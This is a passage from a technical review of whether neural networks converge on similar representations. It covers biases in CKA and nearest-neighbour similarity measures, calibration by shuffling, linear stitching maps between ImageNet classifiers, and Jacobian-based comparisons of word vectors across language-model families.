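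Canonical correlation has a different bias, which rises with width and then falls. For unrelated layers of width d compared on n inputs, the mean squared correlation is about d/(n − 1) until the width reaches the number of inputs, when any two representations match perfectly. Beyond that width, only n − 1 directions can correlate, so the average over all d falls. Raw canonical correlation can therefore favour the narrower of two wide networks. The chance score for nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

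### The depth bias

The second bias comes from the search for the best-matching layers. If network A has L_A layers and network B has L_B, there are M = L_A × L_B pairs, and the highest of M chance scores is usually well above their average. Gröger and colleagues derived a limit on the inflation. If chance scores have mean μ and a spread of at most σ, the expected maximum is at most

μ + σ (√(2 log M) + 1/√(2 log M))

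The limit grows very slowly. A 12-layer vision model and a 24-layer language model have 288 pairs of layers, which puts the limit at 3.7σ above the mean. Doubling both depths gives 1,152 pairs but raises the limit only to 4.0σ. The real effect is smaller than it would be with independent scores, because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

The bias from width and the bias from searching over layers can add up, because deeper models are usually also wider. The search also tends to pick layers with a high effective dimension, where the chance score is highest. Fixing the layer position in advance, as Shi and colleagues did, avoids the search but leaves the width bias in place.

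### Correcting the scores

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance score by shuffling. For a single pair of layers, the procedure is:

1. Compute the similarity score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's representation in A sits opposite that of a random input in B. The widths and variances stay the same, but any real correspondence disappears. Compute the score again.
3. Repeat this at least 200 times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
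4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

This calibrated score is 0 for any similarity that chance could easily produce and 1 for a perfect match. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the uncalibrated score at width 1,024 is 0.625 and the average chance score is 0.50, so the calibrated score is (0.625 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 at the other two widths. The actual threshold is slightly above the average chance score, so the actual calibrated scores are slightly below 0.25.

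When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, the correction has to account for the search across pairs. For each shuffle, one applies the same new order to every layer of B, rescores all the pairs and keeps the maximum. The threshold is then the best match that a search of that size would find by chance. In simulations with random data, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

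Debiased CKA corrects the width bias with a formula. It sets the diagonals of the two similarity tables to zero, since that is where the spurious agreement arises. Writing K and L for the tables without their diagonals, and **1** for a column of ones,

H(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀKL**1** / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

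The second and third terms subtract the mean. For unrelated representations, the score is close to zero at any width and can be slightly negative. In simulations with a single pair of layers, it agreed closely with the calibrated score, but it does not correct for a search over layers.

Murphy and colleagues used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 object photographs. Ordinary CKA was almost as high when they shuffled the brain data as when each scan was paired with the right photograph. Debiased CKA fell to zero for the shuffled data. It also reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas of the brain match early network layers. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a similar problem in representations averaged over generated text, where adding noise or shuffling the inputs raised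 ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that debiased CKA can still be far too low when researchers record only a sample of the units, even if the full representations align perfectly. The error grows with the number of dimensions the representation effectively uses. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the neurons, but less serious for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit.

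Shuffling also tests only whether two networks are related at all, not whether training made them alike. Two untrained networks can be related simply because they process the same pixels. Gröger and colleagues did find calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks with shared random inputs, but Kapoor and colleagues found that the early layers of untrained image networks already align fairly well. Isolating the similarity that comes from training therefore requires a comparison with untrained networks of the same size.

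### The retest on 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original Platonic paper's comparison between vision and language models. They used the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, and compared 12 language models from three families with 17 vision transformers from five, for a total of 204 pairs. For each pair, they kept the best match across all layers. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

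| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Calibrating it takes a lot of computation, so its row covers only the 48 pairs with DINOv2 as the vision model.

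In the debiased CKA row, removing the width bias alone left a correlation of 0.65. The correlation vanished only after a correction that also covered the search over layers. This suggests that the search contributed a good deal to the original trend, even though the theoretical limit grows slowly.

The retest is strong evidence that raw CKA exaggerated the convergence, but weaker evidence that there was none. The correlation of 0.45 for calibrated linear CKA is moderate, and it is unclear why debiased CKA, which should measure nearly the same thing, gives −0.01. The 204 pairs come from only 29 models, so they are far from independent. The correlation also measures how consistently similarity rises with capability, not how much. Every pair remained significantly similar after calibration, by both CKA and nearest neighbours, so all the language models had something in common with the vision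 models, even though the better ones were not clearly closer to them by global measures.

Gröger and colleagues concluded from the neighbour scores that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The networks do not seem to agree on how far apart neighbouring inputs are, because a version of CKA that responds only to very close inputs had raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores of about zero.

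### Is the surviving agreement really local?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs is about 1% of the set, which may be too many to count as local. With so few images to choose from, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may just be the other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* tests this by drawing the neighbours from larger sets of images and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap with k = 10 was 0.135 among 1,024 inputs and 0.008 among 15 million. With a million inputs, better language models no longer had clearly higher overlap at k = 10, but the trend returned when k was raised to 1% of the set.

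Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their overlap as the set grew, so a flaw in the measure does not fully explain the drop. The result implies that the agreement left after calibration mostly reflects broad categories. If so, the "local" agreement that remained and the "global" agreement that vanished may be two measurements of the same coarse structure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and records only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on how strongly they are related. The retest can't show which of these two differences matters, so the paper uses a two-by-two design that varies them separately.

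| | Which inputs are related | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual nearest neighbours | The same neighbours, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | Overlap of spanning trees | The same links, weighted by agreement on distance |

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. With 1,024 inputs it has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. Two unrelated trees would share about two links, whatever the width of the networks. If the inputs form two distant clusters, each input's nearest neighbours may all lie in its own cluster, but the tree must include a link between the clusters.

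You et al. used the same 204 pairs and calibration. Tree overlap was significant in all the pairs and generally rose with model size. Across the pairs, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. They concluded that agreement on which inputs are related extends to the global scale.

That conclusion is less secure than the correlation makes it seem, because the two measures are not independent. If no two distances are equal, the link from each input to its nearest neighbour belongs to the minimum spanning tree. These links make up at least half of the tree, since 1,024 inputs have at least 512 distinct nearest-neighbour links. In the two-cluster example, only one of the tree's 1,023 links crosses the gap. Two networks could therefore have a high tree overlap even if their clusters are arranged differently. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links can be short and that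 the tree captures only one form of global structure.

To test agreement on distance, they kept the shared neighbours and links but gave each one a weight:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

D_A and D_B are the rescaled distances between the two inputs in each network. The symbol τ is now a tolerance, not the calibration threshold. If a link is 10% longer in one network than in the other, its weight is 0.91 when τ = 1, 0.39 when τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 when τ = 0.01.

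The table shows how much of the original score remained at each tolerance, along with the rank correlation between score and model size within a model family, averaged over families.

| Tolerance | Score kept, local / global | Correlation with language model size, local / global | Correlation with vision model size, local / global |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distance test | 100% / 100% | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
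| 1 | 86% / 83% | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 39% / 35% | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% / 5.5% | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% / 0.23% | 0.29 / 0.13 | 0.36 / −0.17 |

The scores are expected to fall under a stricter test, which gives every imperfect match a lower weight. The correlations with size are more informative, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor would not change them. These correlations weakened at both scales, and all four declines from a tolerance of 1 to 0.0001 were statistically significant. The local and global columns are fairly similar except at the strictest settings, which supports the view that the retest's main contrast was between identity and distance rather than between local and global.

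The rows with the strictest tolerances are weak evidence, though. A tolerance of 0.0001 requires distances to agree to within about 0.01%, which nobody would expect of separately trained networks. Scores at that level depend on a few accidental matches, and this noise would weaken any correlation. At a tolerance of 0.1, which is strict but reasonable, the correlation with vision model size was still above 0.7, so agreement on approximate distances may still grow with the size of the vision model.

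You and colleagues found the same pattern with cosine similarity in place of distance, and in 143 pairs of video and text models.

### What this implies for linear maps

As the dial example showed, two networks can have nearly all the same neighbours without a good linear map between them, and their distances can differ even when the map is exact. A trend in linear alignment could therefore exist even if calibrated CKA and Procrustes distance showed none.

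The closest measure in the retest is SVCCA, which keeps the main components of each representation and averages their canonical correlations. Its trend also disappeared after calibration, on the same 48 pairs as Procrustes distance. This is some evidence against growing linear alignment between vision and language models. However, the evidence covers only one family of vision models, and an average over many components could miss a smaller set of shared features.

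Fitting a linear map and scoring it on new inputs avoids the chance scores described above, but it has two dimension effects of its own. The first penalises wide networks. A map from a wider layer has more weights to estimate from the same inputs, so it fits more noise. With n inputs for fitting, d units in network A, normally distributed activations and no penalty on the weights, the expected score on new inputs is approximately

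R²_new ≈ 1 − (1 − R²) (n − 1) / (n − d − 1)

where R² is the score of the best possible map. Suppose that this is 0.80 at every width and that there are 1,024 inputs for fitting. The score on new inputs is then 0.77 with 128 units, 0.60 with 512 and only 0.20 with 768. More inputs or a penalty on large weights would reduce the loss.

The second effect favours wide networks. A wider layer offers more directions from which to predict, even without training. In the earlier example with 100 properties, the match between untrained networks rose in proportion to their width. Gröger and colleagues cite a similar warning from neuroscience, where high-dimensional regressions can make a network look more like the brain than it is. Shuffling does not remove this effect because the wide layer does contain the information needed for the prediction, but this isn't evidence that two networks learned the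 same features.

An experiment needs at least one of two controls to separate learned alignment from the effects of width. It can reduce every representation to the same number of dimensions, as Hoy and colleagues did, or measure untrained networks of each width, as Morcos and colleagues did.

### Which earlier results the biases affect

The retest compared vision models with language models, so it doesn't overturn the experiments in which wider copies of one image classifier were more alike. Those networks shared an architecture, a task and training images. *Back into Plato's Cave* applies the same calibration to pairs of vision models and finds that they remain very similar. The rank correlation between their distances was about 0.95 within a family and 0.82 between two families. These figures show that the similarity is real, but not that it increases with size.

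The biases also affect some of the width experiments less than others. Morcos and colleagues and Roeder and colleagues compared the same number of dimensions at every width, so the chance score should have risen little. The CKA result of Kornblith and colleagues is more vulnerable to the biases. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a layer with 1,000 activations per image would have a chance score of at most about 0.09, far too low to explain values near 1. But a convolutional layer with 256 channels at 16 × 16 positions has 65,536 activations if each position counts separately, and the chance score could then be as high as 0.87. The true figure is probably much lower, because activations at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated, but measuring how much lower would require a calibrated version of the experiment.

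The width bias cannot explain the block structure results, because it would have raised the CKA between large networks, not lowered it.

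## Does depth matter when accuracy is equal?

Larger networks are usually more accurate, and more accurate networks have to agree more often, so most size comparisons can't show what causes the agreement. Comparing networks that differ in depth but not in accuracy would separate the explanations. If capacity makes networks alike only by making them more accurate, depth should stop mattering once accuracy is equal. Deeper networks should still align better if capacity has a separate effect, but worse if spare capacity lets networks differ. If the trend with size comes from measures biased towards wide layers, it should vanish when the layers have the same width. The most useful data come from a 2020 image-classifier study that had a different purpose.

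### Linear maps between ten ImageNet networks

McNeely-White and colleagues fitted linear maps between the final features of ten convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, mapping from each network (the source) to every other (the target). The ten include two ResNets, several Inception networks (whose blocks run filters of different sizes side by side), MobileNet-v2 (designed for devices with little computing power), and NASNet-Large and PNASNet-Large, both designed by automated search.

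They fitted the maps by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and measured mapped accuracy on 50,000 images that neither the networks nor the maps had seen. They reported each result as a percentage change from the source network's own accuracy. For example, ResNet-v1-152 classifies 78.78% of the images correctly with its own classifier and 75.25% when its features are mapped to NASNet-Large's classifier, a change of −4.5%.

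Across the 90 maps between trained networks, the median change in accuracy was −1.9% and the worst was −11.6%. As a control, McNeely-White and colleagues used PNASNet-Large with its random starting weights. Its features reached at most about 5% accuracy through a trained network's classifier, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but far below any trained network.

| Source network | Own accuracy | Features | Parameters | Change, mapped into MobileNet-v2 | Change, mapped into NASNet-Large |
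|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 | 71.1% | 1,024 | 5M | −4.1% | −8.6% |
| Inception-v2 | 73.9% | 1,024 | 11M | −1.7% | −4.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 74.6% | 1,792 | 7M | – | −7.3% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 78.7% | 2,048 | 60M | −2.0% | −4.2% |
| ResNet-v1-152 | 78.8% | 2,048 | 60M | −2.4% | −4.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.9% | 2,048 | 24M | −1.2% | −2.3% |
| Inception-v4 | 80.4% | 1,536 | 43M | −0.7% | −1.0% |
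| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 81.2% | 1,536 | 56M | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| NASNet-Large | 82.7% | 4,032 | 89M | −0.3% | – |
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 4,320 | 86M | −0.4% | −0.1% |

The least accurate networks lost the most. McNeely-White and colleagues suggested that architectures converge on similar solutions once they are complex enough to solve ImageNet well, and they connected this to Roeder and colleagues' theorem about equal predictions.

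"Complex enough" could mean accurate, large or deep, and the table gives some reason to prefer accuracy. Among the nine networks mapped into NASNet-Large, how little a network lost has a rank correlation of 0.88 with its own accuracy and 0.59 with its number of parameters. Most of the difference comes from the two ResNets, which have 60 million parameters each but lost slightly more than Inception-v2, which has 11 million.

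### Comparing networks of equal accuracy

ResNet-v1-152, ResNet-v2-152 and Inception-v3 all score about 78.8% and have 2,048 features, but the ResNets have 152 layers and Inception-v3 has fewer than 50. Comparing them is nearly a direct test of whether depth matters when accuracy is equal, and there are seven other networks to map them into.

| Target network | Inception-v3 | ResNet-v2-152 | ResNet-v1-152 |
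|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 | −4.4% | −5.3% | −6.5% |
| Inception-v2 | −4.2% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | −1.2% | −2.0% | −2.4% |
| Inception-v4 | −1.6% | −3.0% | −3.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | −1.8% | −3.4% | −3.7% |
| NASNet-Large | −2.3% | −4.2% | −4.5% |
| PNASNet-Large | −2.2% | −4.1% | −4.6% |

The shallower network lost less accuracy every time, an average of 2.5% compared with 3.9% and 4.6% for the ResNets. The random choice of test images can't explain this difference. With 50,000 images, an accuracy near 77% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, while the accuracies used to calculate the NASNet-Large row are 77.10%, 75.39% and 75.25%.

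Four of the seven targets belong to the Inception family, so a shared design may have helped Inception-v3. But Inception-v3 also lost less when mapped into the other three, MobileNet-v2, NASNet-Large and PNASNet-Large.

The two ResNets also provide a small, direct test of whether deep networks resemble each other. When mapped into ResNet-v2-152, ResNet-v1-152 lost 2.2% and Inception-v3 lost 1.6%. When mapped into ResNet-v1-152, ResNet-v2-152 lost 1.1% and Inception-v3 lost 1.2%. Although the ResNets share a depth of 152 layers and most of their design, neither predicted the other clearly better than Inception-v3 did.

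Inception-v3 does less well than the ResNets as a target. MobileNet-v2 lost 5.3% when mapped into Inception-v3 but only 4.0% and 4.5% when mapped into the ResNets, and the two weakest Inception networks show the same order. Inception-v3 may have features that the others lack, which would make it a better source and a harder target. *Inception and ResNet features are (almost) equivalent*, an earlier study by the same group, similarly found that Inception-v4 extracted the information that ResNet-v2-152 did, while ResNet-v2-152 extracted most but not all of what Inception-v4 did. Because Inception-v4 is more accurate than ResNet-v2-152, that comparison alone could not separate the effect of design from that of accuracy.

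Two other pairs are less closely matched, and they give conflicting results. MobileNet-v2 is deeper than Inception-v2 and slightly more accurate (74.6% against 73.9%). It lost more in all eight comparisons, 6.3% on average against 3.1%, even though it has more features to predict from. But MobileNet-v2 has fewer parameters, and it received smaller images than the other networks, which could have made its features harder to match with theirs.

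Inception-ResNet-v2 is deeper than Inception-v4 and has the same number of features. The deeper network lost less on average, about 1.1% against 1.5%, over the five weakest targets that are outside the pair and have clear figures for both networks. It is also 0.8 percentage points more accurate, so accuracy could explain the difference.

### How much three networks can show

The matched networks are counterexamples to the claim that, at equal accuracy and width, the deeper network always has features that map better into other networks. They are also counterexamples to the same claim about the network with more parameters. They can't show that depth makes alignment worse, because Inception-v3 and the ResNets differ in much besides depth.

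Training is one of those differences, because McNeely-White and colleagues downloaded finished networks and had no control over their training. The published recipe for Inception-v3, for instance, includes label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the right class and tends to pull each class's features into a tighter group. This tighter grouping alone might make a linear map work better.

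The accuracies also match partly because McNeely-White and colleagues gave all three networks images of 331 × 331 pixels, which raised the accuracy of ResNet-v1-152 by two percentage points and that of Inception-v3 by less than one. Google had reported 76.8% for ResNet-v1-152 and 77.8% for ResNet-v2-152 on images of 224 × 224 pixels, and 78.0% for Inception-v3 on images of 299 × 299. At those sizes, Inception-v3 would have been slightly more accurate than the other two.

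All seven rows of the table use the same three source networks, so they are not independent experiments either. A second ResNet-v1-152 trained from another random start might have lost more or less, and the study has no repeated runs from which to estimate that variation.

With those reservations, the result fits the spare-capacity view better than the rival views. Inception-v3 has 24 million parameters and matches the accuracy of the ResNets, which have 60 million, so it may be closer to the minimal networks that Yamins and Nayebi describe. But a parameter count does not show how many units either design needs for ImageNet.

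### Perfect mapped accuracy without any shared features

All of these comparisons rely on mapped accuracy, and McNeely-White and colleagues proved that it can be high when two networks have nothing in common. As before, write the two networks as C_A f_A(x) and C_B f_B(x), with classifiers C and features f. Suppose that the rows of C_B, one per class, are linearly independent. Then C_B has a right inverse,

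C_B⁺ = C_Bᵀ (C_B C_Bᵀ)⁻¹

with C_B C_B⁺ = I. Now choose the map M = C_B⁺ C_A. Passing A's features through M and then through B's classifier gives

C_B M f_A(x) = C_B C_B⁺ C_A f_A(x) = C_A f_A(x)

These are exactly network A's own class scores. The mapped accuracy therefore equals A's accuracy, and B's features f_B appear nowhere in the calculation.

In an example with two classes, network A has two features, which it uses directly as class scores, and network B has three features and a classifier with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The formula gives a map M with rows (½, 0), (0, 1) and (½, 0). For an image with features (3, 1) in A, M gives (1.5, 1, 1.5), which B's classifier turns into the scores (3, 1). The result would be the same if B's real features for that image were (−7, 20, 0), or different random numbers every time.

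The rows can be independent only if B has at least as many features as there are classes. All ten networks meet this condition because they have at least 1,024 features for 1,000 classes, but a ResNet-18 would not because it has 512.

McNeely-White and colleagues avoided this map by fitting theirs to the features alone, without the labels or either classifier. They also mapped trained features into the untrained PNASNet-Large and got less than 0.1% accuracy, whereas the exact map would have kept all of the source's accuracy. They took this as a sign that their method was safe.

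The control with the untrained network is weaker than it looks, because that network's classifier is also random. The network's own features score only 0.07% through it, so even a perfect map into those features would have scored 0.07%. The low result confirms that the fitted map was not the exact one, but it would have been just as low whether or not the features matched.

### How the labels get in anyway

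Fitting without labels removes only part of the problem. Ridge regression has a formula for the map it finds:

M = S_BA (S_AA + λI)⁻¹

Here S_AA is the average of f_A f_Aᵀ over the training images, S_BA is the average of f_B f_Aᵀ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Multiplying both sides by C_B gives

C_B M = [average of (C_B f_B) f_Aᵀ] (S_AA + λI)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the ridge regression solution for predicting B's class scores, C_B f_B, directly from A's features. Mapped accuracy is therefore the accuracy of a linear classifier on A's features that was fitted to B's scores. B learned those scores from the labels of the same 1.3 million images, and it gives the correct class the highest score for most of them. So the map contains label information from B, even though it was fitted without labels.

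Mapped accuracy can be high even when the map misses most of the variance in B's features. Suppose that A retains only the class of an image, so that all photographs of a given class get the same random vector. If the 1,000 class vectors are linearly independent, least squares with no penalty maps each one to the average of B's features for that class. B's classifier should recognise nearly all of these averages, so mapped accuracy would be close to 100%. But if differences between classes make up only 40% of the variance in B's features, R² is 0.40, because the map misses all differences between photographs of the same class, such as two dogs of the same breed.

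In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found something like this in practice. They could stitch clustered random noise into networks trained on ImageNet, and do the same with networks trained for entirely different tasks on other kinds of data and with classifiers that had very different biases.

When PNASNet-Large's features were mapped linearly into ResNet-v2-152's feature space, ResNet-v2-152's classifier reached about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% on ResNet-v2-152's own features. If the map had reproduced those features exactly, the classifier would have made the same mistakes and scored 78.7%. The gain shows that the map carried over class information from PNASNet-Large and lost some of what was distinctive about ResNet-v2-152's features.

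Accurate networks may also lose so little accuracy because the features of each class form a tight group far from the others. Almost any sensible linear classifier will separate such groups, including one that imitates another network. When the groups overlap, a network does worse with any classifier except the one it trained with. Small losses among the best networks could therefore reflect well-separated classes in each network rather than a shared set of features. Telling these explanations apart requires R², which McNeely-White and colleagues did not report.

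### R² across architectures of similar size

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, reported both measures for a more varied set of models. They fitted linear maps, with a constant term, between ResNets and vision transformers, some trained with labels and some without. They also included ResNets trained to resist small malicious changes to an image, and several versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. All the models except CLIP were trained on ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues describe the models as roughly equal in size, at about 25 million parameters, though their full list also includes ResNet-18 and some tiny and base-sized transformers.

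R² on new images was above 0.6 for many combinations of model types, so the maps often captured most of the variance and not just the classes. It was higher between models with the same architecture or type of training. Mapped accuracy, divided by the target's own accuracy, was also high in most cases. Vision transformers trained on labels were even more accurate through other models' classifiers than those models were themselves, as PNASNet-Large had been.

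A further test makes it unlikely that these maps carried only class information. Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps into a self-supervised ResNet-50 on images from about a third of the ImageNet classes, and these maps worked about as well as maps fitted on all the classes. This would fail if the source network stored a separate random vector for each class, because fitting a map on some classes would give no information about where to send the vectors of the others. The result means that the networks arrange the remaining classes in related ways too.

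They also compared their usual maps into CLIP, which are trained to match its features, with maps trained directly on ImageNet labels. CLIP can sort images into any set of named categories by comparing each image with the names, so a map can be tested on tasks it was not trained for. The label-trained maps did about 5% better on tasks close to ImageNet but 11% worse on unrelated ones, such as recognising hair colours, textures and house numbers. Matching the features preserved information that was lost in training on the labels.

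None of this isolates the effect of depth, but one result does involve networks of different depths. Moayeri and colleagues kept the 40 largest principal components of each model and looked at which components of one model predicted which components of another. In the ResNets trained on labels, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each component depended mainly on components of similar rank in the other network. So an 18-layer and a 50-layer network shared their main directions of variation, in much the same order. Vision transformers trained on labels did not show this pattern, although their depths are similar.

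The fits were worse when the map went from a representation with few dimensions to one with many. Other models mapped well into CLIP, but CLIP did not map well into them, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute mainly to CLIP's smaller number of features. A linear map from 512 features can fill at most 512 dimensions, so if the target had 2,048 uncorrelated features of equal variance, R² could not exceed 0.25. The limit is less severe for real features because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

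Deeper standard ResNets have wider last layers, which confounds any study of depth that uses them. A linear map from ResNet-18 features to ResNet-50 features would fit less well than the reverse map, because the reverse map has more input features. A careless reader could conclude instead that the deeper network has richer features.

R² can also mislead, because it measures explained variance without accounting for how the network uses it. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) fitted maps between the middle layers of large vision models and found that a small mismatch at those layers did not guarantee similar final features, since the target's remaining layers can amplify it. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites the same problem with CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance, which can miss changes that greatly reduce accuracy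 and be sensitive to changes that don't affect it.

According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), training a map on a network's outputs can be too lenient a test of similarity, while matching features directly can be too strict. The paper instead trains the map so that the combined network imitates the target at every layer from the join to the last one before the classifier. When the networks are joined at that last layer, there are no layers in between to imitate, so the practical choice is to report both R² and mapped accuracy. High values for both are hard to explain unless the networks share features well beyond the class labels.

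### The experiment that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied depth at fixed width and accuracy, then fitted linear maps between the resulting networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists how depth, width and type of data affect similarity scores as a central open question.

Several studies come close to testing whether depth affects linear alignment when accuracy is equal. Nguyen and colleagues matched wide and deep ResNets for accuracy, but compared their features using a debiased form of CKA rather than a linear fit. Kornblith and colleagues varied depth, but accuracy changed with it. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* varied only width.

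The study closest to the missing experiment uses artificial languages. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated sentences from a hidden tree. Each symbol in the tree expands into two symbols on the level below, and the bottom level gives the words. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have their own rules and symbols for the lower ones, so a sentence in one can have an exact translation in the other. The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next word and measured how similarly the transformers represented a sentence and its translation.

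In this world, we can calculate how much depth a network needs. Computing the best possible prediction means going up the tree from the words and then down again to the next word. This takes 2L − 1 steps for a tree with L levels, or seven for the four-level trees that Doshi and colleagues mostly used. Similarity between translations was low near the input, highest in the middle layers, where the network uses the shared upper levels of the tree, and low again near the output. When they varied the number of layers, every network with at least 2L − 1 layers showed the same overall pattern, with extra layers only stretching it out.

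This is the clearest support so far for a threshold beyond which extra depth makes no difference because the network already has room for the computation. It also agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that the larger of two Qwen models seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. But the test with extra layers concerns the general shape of the similarity profile, not small differences in its height, and the measure compares rankings of neighbours rather than linear fits. The languages also have a fixed, known number of levels, whereas nobody knows whether recognising photographs has a comparable minimum depth, or whether a 50-layer network is already past it.

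The experiment would be practical for image classifiers. One could train ResNets with the same block design and final width at, say, 26, 50, 101 and 152 layers, with ten random starts for each, and fit maps between all pairs at each depth. Maps between networks of different depths would show whether deep networks are more similar only to each other or to networks of every depth. The experiment should measure R² in both directions and mapped accuracy, test maps on classes they were not fitted on, and include untrained networks of every depth. Any CKA scores would need the calibration from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

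Matching accuracy is hard because deeper ResNets usually end up more accurate. Researchers could lower their accuracy by, for example, stopping training early or using fewer training images, but either choice could change the features directly. Fewer images could also produce block structure. A safer design would match the networks' accuracy in more than one way and keep only the results that hold for every method. It would also record how far apart the networks' log probabilities are.

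Deeper networks would still have more parameters. A second set of networks could keep the parameter count constant by narrowing the middle layers of the deeper ones and leaving the final width unchanged. If the deep networks aligned differently from the shallow ones in the first set but not in the second, the cause would probably be capacity. If they differed in both sets, that would be the first good evidence that depth itself matters.

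## Does the pattern hold in language models and across modalities?

The capacity explanation is harder to test in language models than in image classifiers, because developers rarely change one thing at a time. A larger model in a family usually has more and wider layers, and has often been trained on more text. It also predicts text better. Researchers mostly compare finished models, so they can correct for biased measures but can't remove these differences.

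### Comparing words by their effect on the output

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They gave each word a vector at each layer, which records how that layer's representation affects the model's tendency to produce the word, and compared these vectors instead of the representations themselves.

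Write h for the representation at one layer and one position in the text. Let J be the matrix that gives the average effect of a small change in h on the final representation, at that position and later ones. A change δ in h then changes the final representation by about Jδ. The model scores word t by the inner product of the final representation with the word's output weights u_t so, leaving aside a rescaling step, the score changes by

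u_t·(Jδ) = (Jᵀu_t)·δ

The word's vector at this layer is v_t = Jᵀu_t, which points in the direction that raises the word's score fastest. For example, suppose a layer has two units, J has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the output weights for "dog" are (1, 0). The vector for "dog" is then (1, 2). Raising the first unit by 0.1 raises the score for "dog" by 0.1, and raising the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.2.

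Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or word fragments, and each model family has its own tokenizer to split text into tokens. Murphy and Brostow therefore used 1,456 English words that are a single token in all five families. For each model, they made a table of the similarities between the words' vectors, then used debiased CKA to compare the tables of models from different families.

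| Word vectors compared | Debiased CKA between families |
|---|---|
| First block | 0.50 |
| Late layers (87% of the way through) | 0.78 |
| Late layers, with word co-occurrence statistics removed | 0.72 |
| Late layers, with every block reset to random weights | 0.57 |
| Output weights alone | 0.64 |
| Late layers, with word labels shuffled | 0.002 |

The score with random blocks is high, at 0.57, because shortcut connections carry the trained output weights back through the network even when the blocks are untrained. The blocks' learned weights therefore account for about 0.21 of the 0.78.

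### Layer position and network size

When Murphy and Brostow write that alignment rises with depth, they mean layer position. The rise from 0.50 to 0.78 occurs within each network, so it doesn't show that networks with more layers align better. The score falls back to 0.64 at the last layer, where J is the identity matrix and each word's vector is just its output weights.

The direction of the trend depends on what is compared. In a separate test on video classifiers, Murphy and Brostow defined class vectors in the same way as the word vectors. They found that alignment between these class vectors rose with layer position, while alignment between the same networks' activations fell. The fall matches what Kapoor and colleagues found in image classifiers.

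The trend with network size is smaller than the trend with depth. Late-layer CKA rose by 0.052 for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.022 to 0.087. From 160 million to 32 billion parameters, that slope implies a total rise of about 0.12, less than half the rise between the first block and the late layers. Most of the growth came below about 1 billion parameters, and scores then levelled off. Scores also varied by model family, with Gemma-3 models scoring only 0.66 to 0.71 at every size.

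This is better evidence for a size trend than most, because Murphy and Brostow sampled every network at the same relative layer positions and used a measure corrected for width. Noise in the word vectors is unlikely to explain the levelling-off, since vectors estimated from separate halves of the text were nearly identical.

The levelling-off fits the capacity argument. The spare-capacity view allows for a fall among the largest models. There was no clear sign of one, but these models may have little spare capacity because their training sets are large. Murphy and Brostow did not match the models on how well they predict text, so better prediction alone could explain the rise below 1 billion parameters.

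### Why a rotation is almost enough

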